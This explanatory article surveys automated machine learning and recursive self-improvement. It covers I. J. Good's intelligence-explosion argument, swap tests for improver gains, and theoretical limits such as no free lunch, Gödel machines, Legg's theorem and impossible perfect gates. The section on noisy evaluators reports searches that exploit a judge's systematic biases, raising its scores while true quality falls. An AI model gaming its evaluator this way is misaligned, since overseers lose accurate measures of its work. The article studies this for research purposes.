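# Automated machine learning and the prospect of self-improvement without a practical ceiling

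## What AutoML is and what "no practical ceiling" would mean

Automated machine learning (AutoML) uses programs to choose a learning system's data preparation, model, settings or learning rule. Engineers otherwise make these choices themselves, mostly by trial and error. Researchers have written such programs for decades, and language models now often run the search for good choices.

An AutoML program produces a learning system, and now it is often one itself. This raises the question, much older than the field, of whether improved machines could take over the work of improvement and continue it until no limit on learning matters in practice. The answer depends a good deal on what "no limit" means and on what improves.

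### A learning system and its settings

To build a learning system that names the bird in a photograph, an engineer collects photographs labelled with their species and runs a training procedure on them. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (Bischl, Binder and colleagues, 2021) represents this procedure as a function, *f* = *I*(*D*, *λ*). The learner *I* takes a data set *D* and a list of hyperparameters *λ*, and returns a model *f* that maps a new photograph to a species.

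Training sets the model's parameters, which are millions of numbers if the model is a large neural network. Hyperparameters are settings that someone has to fix before training starts. The standard example is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. If the rate is too high, training overshoots good values, and if it is too low, training takes very long to reach them.

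A neural network also has an architecture, which specifies how many layers it has, what operation each performs, and how they connect. In the simplest case, which *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) describes as a chain, each layer takes the output of the layer before it. In more elaborate designs, a layer can take the outputs of several earlier layers. Like the learning rate, the architecture is normally set before training begins.

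Training reduces a model's error on the training photographs, but a flexible model can achieve this by fitting quirks of those photographs. This is called overfitting, and it is why engineers test a model on data it has not seen.

### One round of an automated search

Hyperparameter optimization automatically searches for good hyperparameters, and neural architecture search (NAS) automatically searches for a good network structure. Both take a lot of computation because the problem is nested, meaning that each step of the search requires training and validating a model (Klein, Seeger and Archambeau, 2021, *Hyperparameter Optimization*).

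Elsken and colleagues sort NAS methods by three components, which also describe AutoML searches in general. The search space is the set of designs the search can propose. The search strategy is the rule for picking the next design to try. The performance estimate is a measurement that stands in for how well a design would do on new data.

Suppose the engineer has 10,000 labelled bird photographs and splits them into 7,000 for training, 1,500 for validation and 1,500 for a final test. The search space contains four learning rates (0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1) and four network depths (2, 4, 6 and 8 layers), which makes sixteen designs. The strategy is to change one setting at a time and keep the change if the validation error falls. The performance estimate is the share of validation photographs that a network gets wrong after ten passes through the training data.

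The best design so far has a learning rate of 0.1 and four layers, and it misnames 270 of the 1,500 validation birds, or 18 percent. One round then goes like this:

1. The strategy proposes a learning rate of 0.01 and leaves the depth at four layers.
2. The program trains a fresh network with these settings on the 7,000 training photographs.
3. The new network misnames 180 validation birds, or 12 percent.
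4. Since 12 is lower than 18, the new design replaces the old one, and the next round starts from there.

In the next round the strategy might try six layers, get 13 percent, and drop the change. The figures are made up, but a coding exercise in Dive into Deep Learning's *What Is Hyperparameter Optimization?* follows the same basic steps. It sets a learning rate, trains for a fixed number of passes, and returns the validation error.

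The 1,500 test photographs matter because the search picked its winner by validation score, which is partly luck. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calculates how much apparent progress luck alone can produce. Suppose a program tries 99 changes, none of which improves anything, and each score contains independent random error. If the program keeps every change that beats the best score so far, it will keep about four on average, and its score will rise while its true performance stays flat. A held-out test guards against this because it uses tasks that played no part in choosing which changes to keep.

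The bird search also has a ceiling. Once the program has tried all sixteen designs, it has found the best one and can't improve on it. Larger spaces have the same limit, but it is harder to see. Elsken and colleagues note that building prior knowledge into a search space makes the search easier but also introduces human bias, which may keep the search from finding building blocks beyond current knowledge.

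Language-model agents loosen the restriction. *MLE-STAR* (2025), which presents one such agent, contrasts the predefined search spaces of earlier AutoML with agents that explore program code directly. *AgentX* (2026) distinguishes three levels of this newer automation. At the lowest level, people still specify the task, the objective and most of the procedure, and the agent fills in a recognizable pipeline. At the middle level, agents search over working code and the record of past experiments. At the highest level, they take on research problems and must also judge whether a result is new and whether the evidence supports it.

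Nobody can list all the programs an agent might write, so the ceiling imposed by having only sixteen designs is gone. But the search still needs an evaluator, the test, benchmark or judge whose score decides which changes to keep. Even an agent that can write any code can still run out of changes that raise its score on a fixed validation set.

### AutoML, meta-learning and recursive self-improvement

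The bird search does not change its own rules. An engineer could run it on a hundred data sets, and it would search the hundredth the same way as the first, changing one setting at a time.

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, uses experience from earlier learning tasks to learn new ones better. A meta-learning program might predict from a data set's features which learning algorithm will suit it, or find starting parameters from which a network can learn a new task in a few training steps. In a typical meta-learning system, people write the outermost procedure, and the system doesn't change it. Elsken and colleagues define NAS as a subfield of AutoML that overlaps with both hyperparameter optimization and meta-learning.

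Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that repeated optimization alone does not establish it. Lowering a bird classifier's error makes it better at identifying birds but no better at tuning classifiers. Recursive self-improvement becomes possible when the improved system can take over the job of proposing changes. The obvious candidate is a language model that helps train its successor, which then takes over that work. Researchers still have to measure whether the successor does the work better.

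### I. J. Good's argument

The classic case for a runaway process predates all of this. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave it in a few sentences, which come apart into steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
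3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on down the line, **with each gain making the next no harder to get**.
5. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good moved straight from the third step to the fifth, but his argument also needs the fourth, which is disputed. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) states this step as a "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a machine that is 10 percent more intelligent than its maker can design a machine at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself.

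Chalmers lists three ways in which this might fail. Humans might be near an upper limit of possible intelligence, they might be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or returns might diminish, so that a 10 percent increase leads to a 5 percent increase, then 2.5 percent, and so on. He regards the last as perhaps the most serious, but still finds the thesis plausible because small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. For example, Alan Turing was able to design a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

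In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it cannot show that returns hold up over a long run of improvements. He also doubts that it concerns intelligence at all, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

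His positive case compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. US regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. He thinks replacing the researchers with machines would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problems.

Thorstad seems right that the Turing example is not enough to support the conclusion drawn from it. But the fishing argument also has a gap. It concerns what a fixed amount of research yields, while in Good's scenario the amount of research grows because each generation brings better researchers. The main question is whether research effort or difficulty grows faster, and economists have a formal condition for this.

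Chalmers's argument applies to any capacity, such as programming ability, if systems with more of it can build systems with proportionately more still. It does not strictly require a human-level machine, or even a single thing called intelligence. Skill at designing learning systems is a natural candidate, which brings the argument closer to AutoML. An explosion in that skill would matter to the wider world only to the extent that other abilities rose with it, and Chalmers treats whether they would as a further open question.

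### How endless improvement can still have a ceiling

A process can improve at every round, forever, and never get past a fixed level. Let the first gain be 10 points and let each later gain be half the one before:

10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 20

After five rounds the total is 19.4, and after ten it is 19.98. Every round adds a gain, but the total never passes 20. In general, if the first gain is *a* and each gain is *r* times the previous one, with *r* between 0 and 1, the total approaches *a*/(1 − *r*). If the gains do not shrink, the total has no bound. It grows by 10 points each round when *r* is 1, and by a larger amount each round when *r* is above 1.

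Percentage gains can also continue forever without exceeding a fixed limit. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, with increases of 10, 5, 2.5 percent and so on, infinitely many generations would raise the total only about 21 percent above the starting point.

The height of the ceiling depends heavily on *r*. If each gain is 90 percent of the last, the limit is 100 instead of 20, and at 99 percent it is 1,000. The early rounds of such processes look much alike. Gains of 10, 9.9 and 9.8 could be the start of a series with a limit of 1,000, or a steady 10 measured with some noise. A short run of successful rounds is therefore weak evidence of where a process will end.

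Shrinking gains do not always produce a ceiling in principle. If the gains are 10, then 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on, the total eventually passes any given number. But it takes 12,367 rounds to pass 100, so the process still has a very firm ceiling in practice.

These gains are per round, and rounds can get shorter. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version of the argument by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which machines double their own speed after two years, again after one more year, again after six months, and so on. Those intervals add up to four years, by which time the number of doublings would be infinite. This is the same halving series that limited the total gain earlier, but here it limits the total time. As Chalmers grants, physics rules out infinitely many doublings, since limited energy alone would prevent them.

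### Three readings of "no practical ceiling"

People who speak of improvement without limit can mean quite different things.

*Gains never end in principle.* This is a mathematical claim about the whole future of the process. Known physics counts against it for any real machine, and the slow series above shows that gains could continue forever without making a practical difference to anyone.

*Growth accelerates without outside inputs.* Here progress speeds up even though the number of staff and chips stays constant, because the improved systems supply the extra effort. Faster progress is not enough to show this if the developer was also adding staff and chips.

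Thorstad points out that "accelerates" also needs care. A quantity that grows by 2 percent a year accelerates in the sense that it gains more each year than the last, but it takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Most models of an intelligence explosion assume that the percentage rate itself rises. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad cautions against projecting such curves, using the example of world population, which grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century. A well-known model from 1960 projected that it would reach infinity by 2026, while United Nations projections from 2019 show it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

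*Gains run far past human level before they stop.* On this reading, there is a ceiling, but it is very high. Chalmers's benchmark for superintelligence is a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Reaching that level takes a finite number of steps, so the proportionality thesis has to hold only for those steps. At a steady 10 percent gain per generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. The process can be slow and can depend on people and new chips.

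Evidence can easily support one reading without supporting the others. An AI that levelled off at a thousand times human ability would refute the first reading and satisfy the third. A feedback loop might also accelerate for two years on a fixed stock of chips and then stall just short of the best human researchers. A practical ceiling is a level beyond which further gains are too small or too costly to matter, and the third reading is closest to that meaning.

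### Five claims and the test for a better improver

All three readings are about the long run, but experiments cover only a few rounds. Chen and colleagues distinguish five claims that a study of a self-improving system might make and match each to the evidence it needs.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final system outperforms the initial one | A held-out test of both on equal budgets, with a grader independent of the one that guided the search | A higher score on the tasks that guided the search |
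| Accumulation | Performance rises over successive rounds | A held-out score at each round, on a fixed set of tasks | A single held-out test at the end |
| Repeatability | The whole process yields gains when run again | Two or more independent reruns with held-out scores, and the spread between them | Repeated scoring of one finished system |
| Improver gain | Given identical starting systems and equal resources, the newer version of the improver gets further than the older version | A swap test | A better final system, or an improver that is open to editing |
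| Compounding | Improver gains themselves grow from round to round | Repeated swap tests over a stated horizon, with the total cost | A few good rounds, or development scores that rise faster and faster |

A study can establish some of these without the others. For example, ordinary AutoML can deliver a better product, accumulate gains over rounds and do so every time, all with a search program that never changes. Many useful systems work this way, but they are not recursive, because recursion requires improver gain.

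The swap test isolates the improver gain. Suppose an agent has been tuning the bird classifier and has also rewritten its own search program ten times. The experimenters make two identical copies of one version of the classifier, including its code, data and parameters. They give one copy to the search program from round 1 and the other to the search program from round 10, with the same budget of trials and computing time for each. They then score both resulting classifiers on held-out photographs. If the early program lowers the error from 12 percent to 11 and the late one lowers it to 9, the improver gain at that starting point is two percentage points. The gain may differ at other starting points, so a careful study states which ones it used or averages over several.

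Comparing the gains from earlier and later rounds of the original run does not reliably show whether the improver got better, as Chen and colleagues demonstrate with a small example. Two states of a system, A and B, both score zero on the benchmark, but B is easier to improve, so any improver gains 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. If a run has its early improver at A and its late improver at B, the late one appears better by 0.7 even though the two are equally good. Gains can also shrink while an improver gets steadily better, because the system it works on is nearing the top of the scale. In an ordinary run the system and its improver change together, so more data of the same sort will not separate their effects.

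A more common experiment compares a full run in which the improver may change with a full run in which it stays frozen. This measures whether letting the improver change gives better results over the whole run. But the two runs soon produce different systems, so the comparison cannot by itself show that the late improver would beat the early one from the same start. Chen and colleagues found actual swap tests in only 4 of 26 studies that claimed a better improver.

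A claim of compounding needs still more evidence, because the round-10 program could beat the round-1 program by two points even if the process were about to level off. The experimenters would have to repeat the swap test at later rounds, find that each new improver beats its predecessor by a growing margin, and report the total resources used.

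## Mathematical results on the limits of searching for better learners

A theorem can cover every round of improvement, not just the few that an experiment can test. But every theorem rests on assumptions, and some of the best-known limits on learning assume conditions that don't hold in the real world or concern guarantees that engineers don't ask for.

### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. For example, if each of the sixteen designs in the previous section's bird search is either good or bad, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible tables of results, and the theorem gives each table equal weight.

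The first design a search tries is good in half of the tables, whichever design it is. If that design turns out to be good, 32,768 tables remain possible. Any second design is good in exactly half of those, whether it is the first design's nearest neighbour or the most distant one. Results so far therefore give no information about untried designs, so a search that stays close to good results does no better than one that picks at random or one that moves away from good results.

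The full theorem covers any finite number of designs and scores, for methods that never test the same design twice. Averaged over all possible problems, even a method that another program has spent years improving is no better than the crude one it replaced.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) applies the same reasoning to learning from examples. If there are 200 bird species and every way of assigning species to photographs is equally likely, the training labels give no information about other photographs. Any learning algorithm therefore misnames 199 of 200 unseen birds on average, the same as random guessing.

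The usual reply is that real problems are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. If they were, as the 2011 paper points out, tomorrow's sky would be as likely to be green as blue even after a thousand years of blue skies. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes this precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Among random strings of a given length, at most one in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself, and the bound halves with each further bit. Ordinary text and photographs compress by far more than that, so they have structure that a learner can exploit.

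In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) agrees that the even mixture of problems is not a claim about the world and describes it as a tool for proving other results. Other theorems establish "free lunches", where one algorithm does beat another from the outset. But Wolpert insists that some assumption about the problems is always necessary, even to justify choosing between models by their validation scores.

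An AutoML system can therefore get better at some class of problems, but not at every problem. If that class includes the problems people actually have, the theorem doesn't limit how much the system can improve on them.

### Irreducible loss

Language models have a more concrete floor. They learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, and their loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses with a formula:

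L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the model grows, the third shrinks as the data grow, and E stays constant. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed much of the data from a figure in the original paper and refitted the formula. The last two columns of the table below show each fit applied to Chinchilla, the original paper's main model, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

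| Fit | E | A | B | a | b | Predicted loss | Loss above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 411 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.937 | 0.247 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482 | 2,085 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 1.974 | 0.157 |

The fits give nearly the same estimate of how well Chinchilla predicts text, but their estimates of how much it could still improve differ by about a third. The lowest achievable loss is therefore rather uncertain, even with data from hundreds of trained models.

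A coin toss shows why loss has a lower limit. If a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, the best possible forecast is "90 percent heads" on every toss, and its average loss is 0.325, which is the coin's entropy. No forecaster can lower this expected loss by studying past tosses. In general, a model's expected loss equals the entropy of its data source plus a non-negative penalty for the difference between its probabilities and the true ones. A better architecture can reduce the penalty to zero at most, but it cannot change the entropy, which is a property of the text.

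The fitted E is an estimate of that entropy from one family of models. If every model in the family missed some pattern in the data, E would be too high, and a different architecture could lower it somewhat, but not below the true entropy. AutoML can lower A and B or raise the exponents, so that a model gets close to the minimum loss with less computation.

The floor is also specific to one data source and one task. People's chess moves are partly unpredictable, which limits how well any program can predict them, but chess programs that learned by playing against themselves beat every human player. A model can't determine tomorrow's score from match reports, but a system that observes the match can record it. Running an experiment or executing code also gives a program information that was never in its training text.

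This matters because developers may soon run short of text. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. It suggests that developers may overcome this fairly smoothly by training on data that systems generate through interaction, in simulations and in the real world. If this is right, E limits one method of training and is little evidence of a limit on learning as a whole.

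### The Gödel machine

EURISKO, a self-improving program from the early 1980s, could rewrite its own problem-solving rules. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and pruned unproductive rules by hand. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a design that would not need such a user, because it changes itself only after proving the change helps.

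The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher and a list of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the cost of each operation, the machine's own initial code, whatever its builders know about the environment, and a utility function, such as the reward it can expect over the rest of its lifetime. It then works as follows:

1. The proof searcher generates a candidate rewrite of the machine's code.
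2. It looks for a proof that making this rewrite now yields more utility than leaving the code alone.
3. If it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

The second step is demanding because leaving the code alone includes the option to keep searching for a better rewrite. A successful proof must therefore also show that rewriting now is better than waiting. This is why Schmidhuber calls such changes globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the available resources.

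Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 shows that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. This limits the machine because it adopts only rewrites that it can prove helpful. Some rewrites would help even though the axioms are not enough to prove it, and the machine must ignore them even with unlimited computing power.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that a machine that must prove a new program is better before adopting it misses infinitely many improvements. In the paper's simplest example, a program scores 1 if it stops and prints 1, and 0 otherwise. Proving that a new program beats the current one requires a proof that the current one scores 0. If the current program runs forever, the machine has to prove that the program never stops, and no sound proof system can prove every true statement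 of this kind.

A related obstacle is that a consistent formal system can't prove its own soundness, so it can't fully certify a successor that reasons in the same way. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that such results limit recursive self-improvement but don't rule it out.

Schmidhuber plays down the missed rewrites, arguing that humans could not do much with an unprovable improvement either. This seems wrong about engineering, where people adopt changes to learning systems because they scored well in tests, and hardly any change to a large neural network comes with a proof that it will help. The limit applies to machines that require proof. Later programs that use testing instead avoid the limit but make some mistakes.

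### Why a universal predictor cannot be simple

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no short program can learn to predict every endless sequence of 0s and 1s that some program can generate, even with unlimited data and computing time. Such a predictor would be an attractive goal for a search over learners. Legg counts a sequence as learned if, from some point on, the predictor gets every next symbol right.

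The proof uses a program that can be written for any predictor. The program runs the predictor, outputs the opposite of its prediction, and repeats this forever, so the predictor gets every symbol wrong. The program is just the predictor plus a few lines, so the sequence it outputs is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor able to learn all sequences up to complexity *n* must therefore have a complexity of at least about *n*. Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly more complex than *n* can learn them all.

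This limits a program that improves itself in isolation, with no outside data or random numbers. The original program and the number *t* are enough to reproduce its version after *t* rounds. Writing down *t* takes about fifty bits for a trillion rounds, so the trillionth version is at most about fifty bits more complex than the original. By Legg's theorem, it cannot learn all sequences up to a much higher complexity than the original could have. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* mentions a logarithmic growth limit of this sort, due to Mahoney (2010).

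This limit on complexity is less severe than it sounds, because a program can become far more skilled without becoming more complex. The rules of chess, for example, take up little space, and a short program with enough computing time can derive perfect play from them. Real AutoML systems also don't work in isolation. They take in new data, and a single photograph can contain millions of bits.

The sequences that require complex predictors are also unlike the data produced by any process people are likely to meet. Legg proves that one small, fixed predictor can learn every sequence whose *n*th symbol, from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. In any other sequence, however far it runs, there are always later symbols that take at least 2ⁿ steps. At the 300th symbol, 2ⁿ is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

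But the small predictor is far too slow to use, and a version of the theorem holds again when complexity includes running time. A fast predictor fails on the sequence that inverts its own predictions, and generating that sequence takes little more computation than running the predictor. So every real learner has problems about as complex as itself on which all its predictions are wrong. An adversary could construct these problems, but there is no reason to expect many of them in ordinary work.

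Legg's last theorem bears more directly on the search for better learners. For any level of complexity, there are programs that learn all sequences up to that level. But beyond some level, which Legg puts at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system, no proof can establish that any particular program is one of them. Legg infers that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. This is close to an argument for AutoML, which can search by trial and error without such proofs.

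Genewein, Legg and colleagues describe AIXI, an idealized agent that provides a theoretical maximum to compare real systems with. It earns the highest possible average reward over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. No computer can run AIXI. Programs can approximate it ever more closely, but brute-force versions need very rapidly growing computing power to keep improving steadily. Even the best imaginable learner therefore has a finite score on this measure, and nobody knows how far below that score a practical system would have to stop.

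### Selection by a noisy evaluator

Testing instead of proving introduces error. To see how much this error matters, suppose a search proposes *N* candidates whose true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator adds independent normal noise with the same standard deviation, and the search keeps the candidate with the highest score.

Half of the variation in scores is then noise, so the best estimate of a candidate's true quality is half its score. The expected maximum of *N* standard normal numbers, *m*, is 2.51 for *N* = 100 and 3.85 for *N* = 10,000. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's expected score is √2 × *m*, and its expected true quality is half that, or *m*/√2.

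| Candidates | Winner's score | True gain | True gain with a perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 10,000 adds less than one standard deviation of true quality. With a perfect evaluator, fewer than 200 candidates would give the same 2.72. In principle the gain never stops growing, but it grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of *N*, so slowly that in practice there is almost a ceiling.

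*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives the general rule that the true gain equals *m*, the gain from a perfect evaluator, times the correlation between score and true quality. If the noise in the score is independent of true quality and has the same variance, the correlation is 0.71. In the paper's simulation of 4,096 candidates, an evaluator with a correlation of 0.5 achieved 50.2 percent of a perfect evaluator's gain.

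Better measurement can therefore help more than extra candidates. With 400 tests available, testing 400 candidates once each gives an expected true gain of about 2.1, while testing 100 candidates four times each and averaging the results gives about 2.2.

These results assume that all candidates come from the same source. If the winner of each round instead becomes the starting point for the next, and new candidates vary around it with the same spread as before, ten rounds of 100 candidates yield a true gain of 17.7, compared with 2.3 for 1,000 candidates in a single round. Reaching 17.7 in one round would take more than 10¹³⁰ candidates. The logarithmic limit on a single large search no longer applies, because each round adds another 1.77.

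If the true differences between candidates halve each round while the noise stays the same, the successive gains are 1.77, 0.56, 0.15 and 0.04, and the total never passes about 2.5. The gains shrink faster than those differences because noise makes up more and more of each score. The calculation sets no ceiling of its own. Further improvement depends on whether the improver can keep proposing changes that differ enough in quality for the evaluator to tell them apart.

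Independent noise is also the mildest kind of error, because in this model a larger search never makes the expected result worse. Real evaluators make systematic errors, such as favoring long or confident answers, and a search can learn to exploit them. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* cites a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues in which models were trained against a fixed learned judge. The judge's scores kept rising, while the models' true quality rose and then fell.

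A held-out test does not detect this if its grader shares the judge's preference. Chen and colleagues calculate the resulting error. If the search raises the part of the score that comes from the judge's preference by 3 points, and the held-out test's grader shares two thirds of that preference, the test overstates the true gain by 2 points on average, however many new tasks it contains.

Many systems now evaluate their own outputs, which can work because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) found that models typically did better when they chose among several candidate answers than when they answered directly, and it treats this gap as a key driver of self-improvement. If training closes the gap, a model has little left to learn from its own evaluations. Noise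 in the evaluations alone slows a search, but the search cannot select for a quality difference that the evaluator cannot detect at all.

### When an automatic gate approves the changes

Moser and colleagues prove that a perfect automatic evaluator is impossible. Their evaluator, called a gate, is a program that takes the current system and a proposed replacement and always returns "accept" or "reject". A gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements and complete if it accepts all of them, and no gate can be both.

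The proof uses the same method as Legg's. Under the earlier scoring rule, a program scores 1 if it stops and prints 1. Suppose the current system scores 0, and the proposed replacement contains a copy of the gate and runs it on its own code. If the gate accepts the replacement, the replacement prints 0 and is no improvement. If the gate rejects it, it prints 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement. Adding randomness to the gate does not help if its error rate must stay below one third on every case. Hiding the gate's code makes such a replacement harder to build, but it still exists.

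For a single gate, this is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, as the paper acknowledges. The paper's more useful results concern gates that engineers build, which test each program under a time limit and consider a fixed number of proposals. Such a gate can be both sound and complete for the score within the time limit by running every proposed program. The self-defeating replacement fails against such a gate because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes longer than the limit allows.

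A time limit can cause another problem, even without trickery. A program might solve all ten tasks in a test correctly but too slowly for the limit, so that its measured score is 0. Suppose an update then makes it solve one task quickly and give up on another. Its measured score rises to 1, while the number of tasks it can solve with unlimited time falls to 9. After five such updates, both numbers are 5. The gate would accept each update because the measured score rose, even though the system had lost half of its ability. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

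The impossibility theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, so it does not show that self-improvement fails. It also does not cover gates that consult a human. The falling true score is more worrying in practice, because timeouts and fixed test sets are standard.

### Fixed vocabularies and growing model families

Even a perfect evaluator can't select a design that the search can't propose. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes this limit from slow search with a small experiment in program repair. Each program combines eight yes-or-no inputs through seven operators, each of which is AND, OR or XOR. This gives 3⁷ = 2,187 programs, each computing a different function.

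Lu compared two ways of finding a program that computes a given function. Blind enumeration needed 1,094 calls to the checker on average. A search that stored the inputs on which earlier candidates had failed, and rejected new candidates that failed on them without calling the checker, needed 10.42. This reduced checker calls about a hundredfold, but not total computation, because the search still had to examine the candidates it rejected. Both methods solved all 2,187 tasks.

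The number of solvable tasks changed only when Lu changed what the program was permitted to edit. If a program may edit only the four operators next to the inputs, it can reach 81 functions. The top operator remains AND, so no search strategy can produce "the first four inputs are all true, or the last four are". Better search and a larger search space are different kinds of progress, and a rising benchmark score does not show which one occurred.

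Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, raise the same issue for concepts. They describe a vocabulary gap, which is the difficulty of inventing new basic concepts instead of recombining old ones. They also describe a verifier gap, which is the difficulty of judging a new concept whose value will show only through later use. Their examples of concepts include "number" and "entropy." Testing entropy only on problems that people could state before they had the concept would have missed some of its value.

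They set two conditions for a useful new concept. Its definition must be shorter than the total length it saves across a family of tasks, and it must bring some previously unreachable tasks within the search budget. Suppose 100 programs of 40 lines each shrink to 30 lines when they can call a shared function that takes 200 lines to define. The total falls from 4,000 lines to 3,200, which meets the first condition. For the second, suppose a solution requires 40 yes-or-no choices in the old vocabulary and 30 in the new one. Blind search then has about a billion possibilities to check instead of a trillion.

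The example also shows why the vocabulary gap is a weaker limit than Lu's locked operator. An agent that writes code in a general programming language can express every program, and it can define new functions. A poor vocabulary makes some solutions very hard to find but rules none out. Cao and Yang themselves mention DreamCoder, a program that builds a library of reusable functions as it solves tasks, though only in narrow formal settings with a supplied evaluator.

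Their paper dates from July 2026, and its view that AI systems rarely extend their own vocabulary now needs some caution. Genewein and colleagues list newer results, including a computer-checked AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an open problem about the limits of quantum speed-ups. AI systems have solved long-open problems without any general solution to the vocabulary gap. The claim about the verifier gap has held up better, because a machine can check a mathematical proof at once.

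A learner that freely enlarges its own family of models runs into a statistical limit. In the standard sense, a family of models is learnable if a learner given enough random examples will very probably choose a model close to the best in the family, whatever the examples are about. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that a self-modifying learner keeps this guarantee if and only if the models it could ever reach have bounded capacity. Capacity is the largest number of examples that a family's models can label in every possible way. If a family can fit any labels, a model's fit to the real ones is no evidence that it will label new examples correctly.

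As a rough guide, the guaranteed error grows with the square root of the ratio of capacity to the number of examples. With a capacity of 10,000 and a million examples, that square root is 0.1. If the learner raises its capacity a hundredfold on the same data, it rises to 1, and the guarantee is empty. The paper proposes accepting a change only if it improves the validation score by a set margin and keeps capacity below a cap that depends on the number of examples. Capacity can therefore keep growing as long as new data arrive. The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every possible data source, and large neural networks often generalize well even when such guarantees are empty.

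### Which results forbid unlimited gains

Physics sets the only absolute limits on a real machine. Genewein and colleagues list the speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, and the maximum information that a finite space with finite energy can hold. The mathematical results rule out narrower things or only increase the resources that progress requires.

| Result | Effect on unlimited gains | What would lift the limit |
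|---|---|---|
| No free lunch | None, unless all possible problems are equally likely | Any structure in real problems |
| Irreducible loss | Forbids them in predicting one data source | Other data, or acting |
| Legg's theorem | Forbids a universal predictor and keeps an isolated program from becoming much more general | Outside data, though no learner becomes universal |
| Incompleteness | Forbids adopting every real improvement by proof | Testing, with some errors |
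| No perfect gate | Forbids approving every real improvement without ever making a mistake | Time limits, which can hide losses |
| Noisy selection | Slows them severely for a fixed source of candidates | A source that improves |
| Locked search space | Forbids them beyond the best permitted design | Wider permissions |
| Vocabulary and verifier gaps | Slow them | New concepts, and ways to judge their worth |
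| Bounded capacity | Ties guaranteed gains to the supply of data | More data |

None of these results quantifies the practical ceiling. Genewein and colleagues note that even the well-understood limits do not easily settle whether a particular ability is possible. Self-improvement could also stall long before it reached any of these limits, because further discoveries became too hard. In the model in Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), such diminishing returns end a period of self-amplification within one research paradigm, though a new paradigm may start another such period.

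## Experiments on hyperparameter tuning and architecture search

The theorems do not establish how much an automated search gains on real data. Most of the controlled evidence from before language-model agents dates from 2016 to 2020 and comes from two small benchmarks. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, usually scored by the percentage of test photographs a network misclassifies. Penn Treebank is a body of English text in which a network predicts each next word. It is scored by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. A network with a perplexity of 60 does as well as one that narrows each word down to 60 equally likely candidates.

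### A network that designs networks

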